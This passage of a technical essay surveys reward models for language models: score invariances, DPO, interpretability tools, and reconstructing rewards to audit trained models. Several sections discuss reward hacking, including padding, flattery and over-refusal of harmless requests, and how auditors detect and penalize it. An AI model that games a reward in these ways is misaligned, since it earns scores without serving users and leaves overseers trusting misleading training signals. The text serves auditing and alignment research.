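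Another way to use a reward model is to draw n answers from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. With two equally likely answers and n = 4, this method keeps the higher-scoring one 94 percent of the time, whether the scores differ by 1 or by 100. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts how well coding agents will do before they finish, relies on the same fact to select the best k attempts.

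| Use of the scores | Add a constant for each prompt | Double all scores | Change scores but keep their order within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n answers | Same result | Same result | Same result |
| Training with a fixed penalty | Same best model | Can change | Can change |
| Choosing answers across prompts | Can change | Same result | Can change |

### The equivalence theorem

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model under the penalty. Their method, DPO, uses this result to train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

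They also show that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which is a canonical form. In the example with β = 1, the scores 2 and 1 become 0.38 and −0.62, and so do 102 and 101. The signs are easy to interpret because training makes answers with positive numbers more common and those with negative numbers less common. But calculating these numbers from an ordinary reward model requires Z, a sum over every possible answer, which Rafailov and colleagues say takes a lot of computation even to estimate.

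The theorem treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) therefore extend the equivalence to rewards for individual tokens. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and two rewards are equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which is potential shaping without a discount. For the shaping to cancel in a comparison, both answers must start from the same prompt and end in a terminal state.

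The extension matters for displays that color each word by its reward. An answer with two tokens and a total reward of 2 could have token rewards of 2 and 0, or −10 and 12. The two versions can be equivalent, but the second might make the first word look like a serious mistake. The token rewards implied by DPO are advantages, so viewers may also mistake them for the goal itself, as described earlier.

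Equivalent rewards can still train a model differently. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard training algorithm at the time, isn't invariant to adding a constant to every answer's score for a prompt. In a simplified update, suppose two answers are equally likely, and each sampled answer moves the model toward itself by half its score. Counting moves toward the first answer as positive, scores of 2 and 1 give possible moves of +1 and −0.5, which average +0.25. Adding 100 to both scores changes the moves to +51 and −50.5. The average is still +0.25, but each step is much larger.

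PPO removes each prompt's constant approximately by learning the typical score for that prompt, and any error in that estimate adds noise. Wu and colleagues instead base each update on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant exactly. Subtracting the average score of a group of answers to the prompt does the same. A display that hides prompt constants is therefore accurate about the best model but may hide a reason for unstable training.

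### When the constants carry information

Developers also use reward models to filter data, for example by keeping the top-scoring 30 percent of answers across many prompts. The constant added to each prompt's scores then affects which answers they keep. Since the comparisons don't determine these constants, we might expect them to be noise, and we might expect filtering to work better after subtracting each prompt's average score.

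Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found the opposite. They tested six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four answers, from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They adjusted each answer's score by subtracting the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged.

With the original scores, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The subtraction lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33. The two largest drops came from models trained on pairwise preferences, so the constants contained useful information even though the training objective did not depend on them. This is probably because a single network scores the answers to all prompts. If it learns from one prompt that a kind of mistake is bad, it may also give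 low scores to all the answers to another prompt when they all contain that mistake.

A second experiment compared otherwise identical reward models trained with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger size, the model trained without this information was slightly better at ranking pairs of answers to the same prompt (76.1 percent correct versus 75.3), but the answers it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 lower on average. A test that compares only answers to the same prompt would therefore favor the model that is worse at filtering.

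These results don't make raw scores safe to compare in general. Anyone who uses raw scores to filter data should first check the selected answers against independent ratings from similar prompts. Even if the constant is informative, it doesn't affect the ideal result of training or best-of-n selection.

### Projecting activity onto the reward head

Several recent tools try to explain what a reward model responds to. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that looks inside the network. The network processes an answer in layers, each of which adds to a running list of numbers, h. At the end, the reward head multiplies this list by fixed weights w and adds a constant b:

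r = w · h + b.

Since h is a sum of contributions from the network's components, multiplying each contribution by w gives that component's exact share of the score. The library can also apply w to the unfinished list after each layer to show how the score develops.

Nadaf tested the library on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, with about 695 pairs of answers. The library's main outputs are differences between the preferred answer and the rejected one, so b and any prompt constant cancel. Its figures for a single answer include both, so a viewer could easily mistake a component that raises the score of every answer to a prompt for one that scores good answers above bad ones.

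Reward differences still depend on each model's scale. On helpfulness pairs, the average gap was 6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. If two answers start out equally likely and β = 1, these gaps would give splits of 99.8 to 0.2 and 52 to 48. The splits would match if ArmoRM's β were 80 times smaller, so the raw gaps can't be used to tell which model has the stronger preference. ArmoRM also combines 19 objectives in proportions that depend on the prompt, and by default the library approximates this combination with a simple average.

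Nadaf measures where a preference forms by finding the first point in the network at which the difference reaches half its final value. Neither a constant added for each prompt nor the reward's scale affects this measure. The point came about 90 percent of the way through the layers in Skywork and between 64 and 78 percent in ArmoRM, depending on the type of pair. It also varied much more between pairs in ArmoRM.

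An explanation that respects the equivalences can still be wrong. Nadaf also tested cause and effect with activation patching, swapping each component's activity between the two answers and measuring how much the score changed. In one Skywork helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution to the score, 5.6, but swapping components in that layer had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.3.

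Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contributions and effects was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that a large contribution can't be assumed to be a cause. As with saliency maps, a viewer may learn where a number appears without learning what would change it. The causal test takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions.

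### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a reward model's scores in ordinary sentences. Its program reads a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, then suggests what the reward model might prefer, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." A second language model tests the suggestion by adding this behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes both tests if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

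The explainer starts by imitating explanations from GPT-4o, and then DPO trains it to favor suggestions that passed both tests. He and colleagues tried it on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of answers and three suggestions for each pair. The table shows the share of suggestions that passed both tests:

| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Best RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
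| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

RewardExplainer clearly does better than the alternatives, but more than half of its suggestions failed at least one test. A display should therefore show each explanation with its test results.

Of the tools considered here, this one follows the equivalences most closely. It compares two versions of an answer to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and it uses only whether the score rises or falls, so the scale doesn't matter. That is ideal for choosing the best of n answers, but it discards the size of the change, which matters for training under a penalty.

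For example, one prompt asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. In another test, removing an invitation to specify the type of wave lowered the score from 4.63 to 4.31. Each counts as one success, but with β = 1, the first change would multiply the edited answer's odds relative to the original by 15, while the second would divide them by only 1.4.

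The test also depends on the rewrite changing nothing else. Two language models gave the rewrites average marks above 9 out of 10 for this, but some published examples are doubtful. In one, the rewriting program added a question about the type of wave by replacing an odd question about whether the moon has water waves. The score rose by 2.5, but part of the rise may have come from deleting the old question.

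He and colleagues then used the explanations to look for preferences unrelated to quality. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six, including preferences for padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They inserted these features into worse answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

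### Reconstructing the reward from a trained model

Sometimes an auditor has a trained language model but not the reward model behind it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to reconstruct the reward by comparing the trained model's answers with those of the same model before training, much as *The Alignment Auditor* does. For each prompt, their program sees one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one. It learns a score R that picks out the trained model's answer:

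P(answer i is from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ) / [sum of exp(R) over all five answers].

A constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels in this formula, so the program can't learn it. The ideal solution is therefore the original reward divided by β, plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If R is 1 higher for one of two answers to a prompt, training multiplied the odds of that answer relative to the other by e, or about 2.7, whatever penalty the developers used.

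Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known rewards. The reconstructed reward agreed with the true one on 84 to 88 percent of pairs. They also trained a new model on each reconstructed reward, and GPT-4 chose its answers over those of the original trained model 46 to 49 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no preference). The second test is especially useful because it depends on behavior, so it wouldn't penalize a reconstructed reward for differing from the true one by prompt constants.

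The next step divides the score into features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each answer with a small number of active features. Each feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by a fixed weight. To find features behind reward hacking, meaning behavior that earns a high score without being good, the program compares contributions on known hacked answers with contributions on the whole dataset:

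hacking index = (average on hacked answers − average overall) / standard deviation overall.

The program flags features with a positive average contribution on hacked answers and an index above 2. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect the index, but adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt can. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the reward of every answer to prompts about safety, which make up 10 percent of the data. Its average contribution is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If all the hacked answers come from safety prompts, its index is (3 − 0.3)/0.9 = 3, so the program flags it. Yet the feature can't have caused the hacking, because it raises the rewards of good and bad answers to the same prompt equally. Subtracting the feature's average contribution to other answers to the same prompt would prevent this false alarm.

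The features the program flagged look more relevant. On a task where models tend to write too much, it flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o labeled as elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats or padding. On a task where models refuse too often, the 19 flagged features involved refusals, hedging and safety phrases. These features mostly describe the answer rather than the prompt, although safety phrases may also be more common with certain prompts.

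The detector for individual hacked answers has a related weakness. It adds the flagged contributions to a constant C and takes the absolute value of the total. C includes the reward head's own constant, which the comparisons can't determine, yet changing C can change which answer ranks higher. For example, if two totals are −1 and 2, the second has the larger absolute value, but lowering C by 3 makes them −4 and −1, which reverses the order. The detector ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the score being exploited, so C probably did little harm in these tests, though removing it would be safer.

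Penalizing the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while correct refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The method is therefore useful for repairing a known fault. But it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of that fault, so it isn't suited to finding a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed.

### Showing differences within a prompt

The formula for the best model under the penalty suggests a simple display. If we divide one answer's probability by another's, Z cancels:

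new odds = old odds × exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β].

For scores of 2 and 1 with β = 1, a display could show the sentence "Training multiplies the probability of the first answer relative to the second by 2.7." Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change this number, and neither does doubling both the scores and β. Unlike the canonical form, it doesn't require a sum over every possible answer. For best-of-n selection, the display only needs to show how the answers rank.

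The safest thing to show people is a pair of answers to the same prompt. People compared such pairs to train the reward model, so viewers can likewise judge which answer is better and check whether the scores agree. They can't check a single score, such as 5, in this way.

However, a comparison hides anything the two answers share. If both cite an invented source and the reward model scores answers higher for doing so, the effect cancels out in the difference between their scores. Rewriting one answer without the source would expose the effect, but only if a person or program tests for it. The viewer therefore needs pairs that differ in many ways, including pairs where only one answer has a fault that the reward model might favor.

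### Answers that nobody compared

Training can also lead the language model to give answers that appear in none of the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty helps keep the language model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so a high enough score can outweigh it.

Suppose a faulty answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above every ordinary answer, all of which have the same score. With β = 0.1, its weight relative to all the ordinary answers combined is

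0.000001 × exp(2/0.1) ≈ 485.

The best model under the penalty would therefore give this answer 99.8 percent of the time. A reviewer who read 1,000 answers from the reference model would have a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. Picking the best of 16 answers would produce it about once in 60,000 attempts. The same reward model could therefore be fairly safe for picking among 16 answers but disastrous for training.

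Real training may never find a single answer that rare. But a fault can take many forms, such as flattery in different words, and training can gradually make all of them more common. As with the robot that moved its spoon behind a person's head, the recorded comparisons can look excellent because they don't include the bad behavior.

To find such answers, researchers could pause during training, draw new answers from the current model, and compare them with the reference model's answers to the same prompts. This would be more efficient than collecting more pairs from the reference model. A display could put the pairs with the largest score gaps first, since those are the answers that training favors most, and hide the scores until the viewer has chosen the better answer. If people often prefer the reference model's answer in these pairs, the reward model is wrong about answers that training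 is already making more common.
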